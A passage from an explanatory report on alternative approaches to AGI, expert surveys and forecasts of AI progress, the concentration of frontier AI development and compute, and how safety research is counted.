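Suppose an agent estimates its chance of winning a game at 0.5. After a move, its estimate is 0.7, but nobody has won yet, so the reward is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.7 − 0.5), or 0.52. Over many games, the final results gradually change the estimates for early positions too. But the method still depends on a reliable final reward.

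The clearest successes are in games. AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. By playing against itself, it surpassed the best existing programs within 24 hours. Silver and Sutton's main example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

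Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build a system that learns without human data. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed.

Leading developers have adopted learning from experience more fully than any of the other rival ideas. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which greatly improved reasoning models, is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. But the models still start from human text, and developers generally fix the weights before release, so an agent that works for a company for a year accumulates notes, but its weights don't change. Researchers don't yet know whether learning continuously would be much better than keeping good notes and releasing new models frequently.

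### Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks are unreliable because they lack explicit rules and facts. A network trained on many multiplications may still get a long one wrong, while a pocket calculator never does. Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine a network's ability to learn with a symbolic program's ability to apply rules exactly.

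DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) shows how this can work. A symbolic program uses fixed rules to derive everything it can from the premises of a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program tries again. The language model learned to make these suggestions from 100 million computer-generated examples. A bad suggestion can't make the proof wrong, because only the symbolic program draws conclusions. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

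Funding comes from large companies, governments and investors. The US defence research agency DARPA has a programme on reliable neurosymbolic systems. Harmonic, a start-up whose model writes its mathematics in Lean, raised $120 million in November 2025.

Leading language models now write and run programs to do calculations, and some write proofs for Lean to check. In July 2025 Marcus argued that the gains from giving models such tools vindicated the neurosymbolic approach. His argument is partly fair, because AI's recent mathematical results would be much harder to trust without a symbolic checker. But the symbolic part is usually an ordinary programming language or proof checker, and the network writes the programs and proofs. Nobody had to write down knowledge of the subject as MYCIN's builders did. So the evidence supports hybrids, but it doesn't show that symbols have to play a large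 part inside the model itself, which was the more controversial claim.

### Brain-inspired designs and brain emulation

Language models need far more data than people do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while developers train large models on trillions. The human brain also uses little power, about 20 watts. Many researchers therefore look to the brain for better designs, though they disagree about which of its features matter.

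The Thousand Brains Project is a non-profit that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta and has received money from the Gates Foundation. It builds on a theory of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in which thousands of small columns of cells each learn models of whole objects. Each column combines what it senses with where it is sensing it, and the columns then vote on what the object is. The project's software learns to recognise objects by moving a sensor over them. Other groups build hardware modelled on the brain. Intel's Hala Point (2024) has 1.15 billion artificial neurons that communicate by brief pulses, which saves energy because inactive neurons do little work. Investors are also interested in data efficiency, and Flapping Airplanes, a start-up working on it, raised $180 million in January 2026.

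A brain-inspired model can do well for reasons other than its brain-like features. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, reported in 2025 that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, after training on about 1,000 examples. The network had only 27 million parameters, and Sapient modelled its slow and fast parts on brain regions that work at different speeds. The organisers of the test measured 32% on puzzles they had kept private. They then replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the score hardly changed. Most of the gain came from having the network revise its answer repeatedly. A Samsung researcher then dropped the brain analogy and got a better score with 7 million parameters.

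Developers of language models have used some features that resemble the brain's because doing so saves money. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, only part of the network processes each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek-R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Nobody claims that this design reproduces how the cortex works.

Whole brain emulation is a more literal way to copy a brain. Researchers would preserve a brain, slice it very thinly, photograph the slices under an electron microscope, trace every neuron and connection, and run the result as a program. The attraction is that nobody would need to understand intelligence to reproduce it. Public agencies have paid for most of the mapping. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues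 turned the map into a simulation with very simple neurons. The simulation predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions they tested. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly's body, although separate software controlled the legs.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's. But nobody has yet fully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons that biologists mapped in 1986. A wiring diagram doesn't show the strength of each connection, how that strength changes with learning, or the effects of chemicals that spread through the tissue. Emulation has contributed nothing to language models, and it seems very unlikely to produce general capabilities before some other approach does, unless AI itself greatly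 speeds up the neuroscience.

### What AAAI's respondents doubted

People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as evidence that most experts expect scaling to fail. The society's president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics, and the society also surveyed its wider community. It published the results in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

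*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the famous result that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also quotes a less famous result, that 77% would prioritize AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI.

It isn't clear how many people the 76% represents, because respondents could skip some topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31%, or about 147 people, answered those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI warns that those 147 or so respondents were self-selected. The same problem would apply to the AGI questions if they attracted people with strong opinions.

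A bigger problem is that the wording is ambiguous. TechSpot took "scaling up current AI approaches" to mean adding computing power and data to current models. On this reading, respondents were saying that a much larger GPT-4 wouldn't be AGI, which many people at frontier developers would have accepted. But the phrase could also cover everything in use at the time, including reinforcement learning, search and tools. Someone who thought that scaling up all of these was unlikely to produce AGI held a much more pessimistic view. Reasoning models made this distinction important, and they were only just appearing while the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

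Other answers suggest that many respondents did doubt neural networks themselves. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 24.8% said three quarters or more. (It's unclear how to measure this share, since a language model that writes a proof in Lean could count as almost entirely neural or as half symbolic.) Three quarters of those who answered about embodied AI agreed that having a body that interacts with the world is important for the future of AI research. The panel's list of weaknesses, as given in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning. The rival approaches are meant to correct much the same flaws.

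The narrow reading has held up fairly well since then, because most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and early 2026 came from work done after pretraining. The broad reading looks much weaker, because methods that existed in 2024, scaled up and refined, have produced agents that complete day-long software tasks and solve famous mathematical problems. The agents still fall short on open-ended work, but it would be surprising if 76% of the same people gave the same answer today.

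Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was on the panel, made a criticism of scaling that applies whether or not it succeeds. According to TechSpot, he told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had come without comparable efforts to understand what was going on.

The respondents' affiliations matter too. Few academics can afford to train a frontier model, so they would have less to do if scaling were enough, while people at companies that have spent billions on scaling have the opposite incentive. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of staff at Anthropic, one such company, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff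 may know more about what is coming, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join Anthropic.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in the previous year. One of the main questions was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is demanding because it includes physical work.

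Each respondent gave three pairs of a number of years and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2022 survey, one year earlier, had put the 50% date thirteen years later, at 2060.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Half of the respondents named years for given probabilities, and their combined answer put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for set years, and their combined answer reached 50% after 34 years. A separate group, asked when all occupations instead of all tasks would be fully automatable, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the date for occupations should be close to the date for tasks, but Grace and colleagues couldn't explain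 the gap of about 70 years. The surveys are probably better at showing which way opinion is moving than at giving dates.

In another question relevant to scaling, respondents considered how much AI progress would have slowed if only half as much of some input had been available over the previous decade. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it the most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms the least. But they considered all the inputs important, which doesn't fit the idea that chips alone explain AI progress.

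Grace and colleagues also asked people in the field about safety research, and 70% of 1,329 respondents thought society should give it higher priority than it had at the time. That was only slightly more than in 2022, though public concern about AI had grown a good deal in between. The survey defined safety research as AI research that primarily aims to minimise potential risks rather than improve capabilities. Its examples were making algorithms easier to interpret for the sake of safety, formal verification, research on long-term existential risks, and policy research. Some respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias, but this made no significant difference to the answers.

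The 70% figure doesn't measure support for slowing AI down or for any particular budget. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace, 27% the current one, and 38% a faster one. Respondents to the safety question also didn't have to say what should get less money or attention in exchange. After reading a description of the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on at that time.

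The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. Only 15% of those invited took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes that bias less likely, but people who responded may still have held different views from others in their group who didn't.

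### Surveys since then

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London think AI Impacts asks the wrong questions. In their view, asking researchers to forecast the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Their own survey included an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Alignment and control made up 4%.

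The two surveys conflict less than this suggests. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. So the 3% is a poor measure of how many researchers take extreme risks seriously. But O'Donovan and colleagues have a good point about probabilities. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked the question.

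O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, before reasoning models were released. They invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Most respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or roughly balanced its risks.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 with 1,580 respondents. The summary is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so expected dates had moved closer again. These answers are also two years old by now. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.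 In 2023, only 35% had preferred slower progress. The two figures are not fully comparable, because "frontier development" is narrower than AI progress in general, but growing concern would be an understandable reaction to the events of 2026.

### How the forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies mostly expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. Their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to 18 months.

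| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
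| First AI solution to an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores than most on both tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. The largest error was in mathematics, where the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were wrong by almost three decades. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

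Todd gives two reasons for these mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles in each period, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to reach 12% next, not 20%.

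Todd's verdict warrants some caution. The forecasts Todd scored included Todd's own, and most were of test scores or revenue, which are easier to settle than whether an AI system is generally capable. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated range of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also gives a more favorable picture of a different group, which had forecast several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Its forecasts were about right on a test of AI research tasks and fairly close on two others. Its one large miss, on a cybersecurity test, was again too low, by 20 percentage points.

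People who followed the field closely could predict the next year quite well. Longer forecasts were less accurate, and their errors were mostly in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive, has been one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described. It even underestimated revenue, giving its largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion.

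None of this shows that scaling will lead all the way to AGI, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will improve and still be right that something is missing. Forecasters have also been more accurate about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

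## Who builds the most capable systems

A handful of companies now train nearly all of the most capable models. Ten years ago, the people trying to build AGI were spread across dozens of mostly small projects, and few of them were training language models.

### The AGI projects of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, twice tried to list every active project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) drew on technical surveys, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference proceedings and web searches. It found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. It found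 72 projects in 37 countries.

Most of that increase came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues also applied the new methods to 2017 and found that at least 70 projects had been active then. A project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown some public activity, such as a paper or a blog post, since the start of 2018. The list left out another 39 projects that said they were working on AGI but showed little evidence of it.

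Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had around 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two projects in Lausanne that simulated brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Both Lausanne projects have since ended.

Fitzgerald and colleagues measured engagement with safety from public statements and activities, and found enough to classify 34 projects. Eighteen were active, meaning they had dedicated efforts on AGI safety. Twelve acknowledged the problem without doing much about it, and four dismissed it. The active projects make up 25% of the whole list but 53% of those with a known position. In the lower figure, projects with no known position count as inactive, which is probably right for most of the hobby projects but could be wrong for a company that keeps its work private. The active share of the whole list had hardly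 changed since 2017, when it was 23%.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that academic projects in particular were neglecting safety. Their numbers support this only weakly. Five of the 13 purely academic projects were at least acknowledging safety issues, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones, so the gap would have closed if one more of the academic projects had done so. The counts also give a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind, which was doing joint safety research with OpenAI at the time. Counting people instead of projects would probably have made the field look more concerned about safety.

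The surveys are a poor guide to where today's systems came from, because groups that didn't think of themselves as building AGI turned out to matter more than most of those that did. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) unless they named AGI as their aim, because there were too many to survey one by one. The rule was sensible, but it excluded Google Brain, some of whose researchers had helped invent the transformer. The survey team also searched Amazon and Alibaba carefully and found no AGI projects.

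### From universities to companies

In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented how companies had overtaken universities. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006. Thompson told MIT Sloan he worried that academics were being "priced out" of the field.

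Companies' share of top AI results grew even faster than their share of AI researchers. They built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, held the top score on a set of 20 benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Academics still wrote most of the papers at leading AI conferences, though the share with an author from a company rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

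Universities have since almost disappeared from the list of notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. OpenAI had the most with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. These numbers come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for reasons such as record performance or many citations. A company that releases several versions in a year can get several entries, so OpenAI's 19 models don't mean it did 19 times as much as a developer with one.

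Paper counts are a poor guide to who is building advanced AI, because the leading publishers are different organisations. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the Chinese Academy of Sciences first, with nearly 20,000 English-language AI articles between 2017 and 2022, followed by four other Chinese institutions. None of the five is a frontier developer.

One part of the shift may be reversing. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford's findings, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia instead of industry. That could help universities do more independent research, but it won't return them to the frontier unless they also get many more chips.

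### How a lead grows

Training costs, data, pay and chips reinforce one another. A company with a strong model attracts customers, whose payments help it rent more chips and train a better model. Investors who expect this to continue will fund the chips before the revenue arrives. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed large new computing deals with Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave.

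Customers also supply information. Millions of people using a model for programming will find faults that a university team would miss. The company can use what it learns to decide what to train next, or train on the conversations themselves if its terms allow. Public text is less of an advantage now because every developer has already collected it. Some companies pay for material that others can't use. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to license articles from the *New York Times* for training.

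Companies compete for researchers with both pay and computing power. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised that their laboratory would have "industry-leading levels of compute". Access to chips matters to researchers because only a few places have enough to test an idea on a large model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, at a time when a PhD student at Stanford or MIT considered ten a luxury. Canada's public research computing service has been able to meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for such chips.

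Newcomers can still break into this cycle. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had computing power equivalent to more than half a million top-end chips, so enough money can buy a place among the largest developers within about three years. Keeping that place is harder. In spring 2026 xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire first giant data centre to Anthropic. Knowledge also spreads from the leading developers when researchers change jobs.

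### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated how much computing power five developers had at the end of 2025. To compare different chips, Epoch converts them to the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It counts the chips a developer uses, including rented ones, which make up most of the chips used by OpenAI and Anthropic.

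| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its disclosed data centre power, 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million | Google's total, less cloud customers and other uses |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Known data centres and an OpenAI memo |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its data centres in Memphis |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Meta's total, less advertising and other uses |

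The range for DeepMind comes from an autumn update, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which gives OpenAI a possible narrow lead.

Converting these numbers into a share of the world total requires assuming how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 3.4 million, which is 21% of 16 million or 28% of 12 million. Epoch adds about another 15% for the laboratories inside Google and Meta, guessing that each gets half of its parent's chips. Together, the five developers therefore probably used somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute.

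Their share of AI compute is smaller than the attention they get might suggest. The rest goes to smaller developers, to running downloadable models, and to systems that most people wouldn't call frontier AI, such as those that choose posts for an Instagram feed. Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A developer that wants a lot of chips quickly usually has to get them from one of these companies, several of which also compete with it.

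The leaders' share is likely to rise. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Then their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. The two companies couldn't keep growing that much faster than the total for long after that, because few other users would be left to displace. Epoch offers this as an illustration, but spending at both companies has kept growing quickly since. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold.

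### Countries and downloadable models

The US also dominates by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading chips.

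China does much better at making models than its share of chips would suggest. Stanford HAI credits it with 30 of 2025's notable models, compared with 50 for the US and five for South Korea. This may partly be because following takes fewer resources than leading, as the leaders have already found out which ideas work. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek has published real improvements in efficiency, which Chinese developers have good reason to look for because they are short of chips.

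The US still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but it could lose some of that advantage. The number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and most of that fall is recent.

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December the gap was about three months for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. The gap also varies by skill. In October, Epoch put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

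So concentrated compute gives a few companies a lead of some months, not exclusive control of what AI can do. That limits what those companies' safety work can achieve, since outsiders can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they have. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. But open weights also let academics study models they could never afford to train.

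Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts companies with fewer chips as frontier developers if they are competitive in capability. So far, though, its estimates cover only the five large American-based developers and leave out the Chinese ones. A safety policy designed around the companies with the most compute could miss a developer that has a tenth as much compute but is only three months behind in capability.

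### Whether concentration narrows research

Many people worry that when a few companies do most of the important work, everyone pursues the same ideas. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that such concentration could reduce competition in research as well as in products.

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tested this in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), which analysed the topics of AI preprints. One of their measures of diversity multiplies the shares of two topics by how different the topics are, and adds up the results for all pairs:

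diversity = sum of (p_i × p_j × d_ij)

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of papers on topics i and j, and d_ij is the distance between the topics. Suppose half the papers are about neural networks for images and half are about neural networks for text, with a distance of 0.2 between the two topics. The diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. If the second half were about symbolic logic instead, at a distance of 0.8, the diversity would be 0.2. A field can therefore have many topics and still score low if the topics are all similar.

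Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in the years before 2020, even though the number of papers was rising quickly. Papers with company authors were less diverse than academic ones and concentrated on deep learning, with less work on other methods, ethics and health. They were also more influential. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding by the same researchers that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others.

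This shows that company research was narrower, but not that companies caused the field to narrow. Deep learning was beating other methods on one test after another, and researchers would have moved towards it even if universities had owned all the chips. Some narrowing is normal when researchers find a method that works. It is harder to tell whether they abandoned other approaches before giving them a fair trial.

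Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. They need a huge number of simple parallel calculations, which ordinary processors were bad at and graphics chips happened to be good at. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Hooker fears that today's chips, which designers have adapted even more closely to neural networks, will make the next unusual idea more expensive to try.

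The AGI surveys contain some evidence of how rival approaches disappear. The number of academic projects fell from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020, mostly because their leaders moved to other work or retired. SNePS, a system for logical reasoning at the University at Buffalo, became inactive when the people running it retired. Nobody had refuted its approach, but no one was left to continue it, and a young researcher in 2020 had obvious reasons to choose deep learning instead.

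The best evidence that some investors will also fund alternatives to larger language models is from 2026, when AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised more than a billion dollars. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, works on world models, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, works on learning from experience. LeCun had worked on his approach at Meta and Silver on his at DeepMind, so large companies had paid for much of the earlier research.

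But this evidence has limits. A billion dollars is about ten days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Being a Turing Award winner or the lead researcher behind AlphaGo helps in raising that much money, and a less well-known researcher with an equally good idea might not be able to meet investors. Both start-ups also use neural networks, which run well on the chips everyone else uses, so their fundraising doesn't answer Hooker's argument about ideas that run badly on those chips. Concentration seems to have limited which ideas people can test on a large scale more than which ideas they have.

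### Laboratories founded out of concern about AI

Three of the leading developers exist partly because their founders were worried about AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology.

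OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. In 2021 a group of OpenAI's researchers, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic after disagreements over safety and OpenAI's direction. The founders of all these companies were concerned about risk, but they also wanted to make scientific discoveries, and later a great deal of money was at stake.

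People who think this was good for safety argue that somebody was going to build advanced AI, so it is better if those in front take the dangers seriously, and that researchers can't learn to control powerful models without having any. Some evidence supports them. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback together in 2017. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for research instead of releasing it. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

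Critics argue that these same people started the race. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and several of Anthropic's other founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed every competitor what to expect from larger models. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the results, to gain time for safety. Instead, GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and ChatGPT led Google's leaders to back a single giant model, after they had resisted earlier pleas for one. Altman joked in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, might have done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people like Altman interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding.

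How much time was lost this way depends on what Google would have done otherwise. Google had invented the transformer and had built an impressive chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, so large language models would surely have arrived without OpenAI. But Google was in no hurry to release one, so OpenAI probably brought the boom forward, perhaps by a few years. Anthropic's effect on the timing is harder to judge, since it released its first product after ChatGPT, when the race had already begun.

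The benefits are also difficult to measure, because they depend on how the founders of these laboratories behave when caution would mean losing their lead. In a model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise, the danger increases when there are more competitors, when they are closely matched, and when each strongly prefers its own success to anyone else's. There are fewer serious competitors now than the surveys' 72 projects suggest, which should help. But the leaders are closely matched, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by people who didn't trust somebody else to build AGI. The pattern continued in 2023, when Musk, who had left OpenAI, set up xAI in the same month that he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. In 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

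## Safety's share of published research

A laboratory's founding story is weak evidence of how much safety research it does. Published papers are better evidence, but one prominent count puts safety at about 2% of AI research and another puts it at 8.3%. Both are probably about right. They differ because they cover different years and different sets of papers, and use different definitions of "safety".

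### Deciding which papers count

No journal or subject category contains all AI safety research, so anyone counting it has to define it first and then apply the definition to far more papers than a person could read.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used citations to find safety research. They started from groups of papers that tend to cite one another and picked out 42 groups in which at least 5% of the papers used certain safety keywords. They kept 13 groups after reading titles, then eight after reading samples of abstracts, with 15,197 papers in total. This method can find relevant papers that use none of the keywords, but it also includes any irrelevant papers in the chosen groups. In one group on testing machine learning systems, about a fifth of the papers were irrelevant.

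The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which belongs to the same Georgetown University centre, trained a classifier instead. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. An article counts only if this is its main subject, so a closing paragraph about social impact isn't enough, and neither is a general gain in accuracy. The definition covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and monitoring. It leaves out most work on privacy, most policy research, research agendas, and the use of AI to make something else safer, such as a high-crime city.

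ETO applied the definition in four steps:

1. Staff read a sample of articles and marked which ones met the definition.
2. ETO wrote simple rules for guessing the staff's answers, for example from keywords, and kept the rules whose guesses were right at least 74% of the time.
3. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles roughly, and trained a classifier on the result.
4. It checked the classifier against a separate set of articles and then ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

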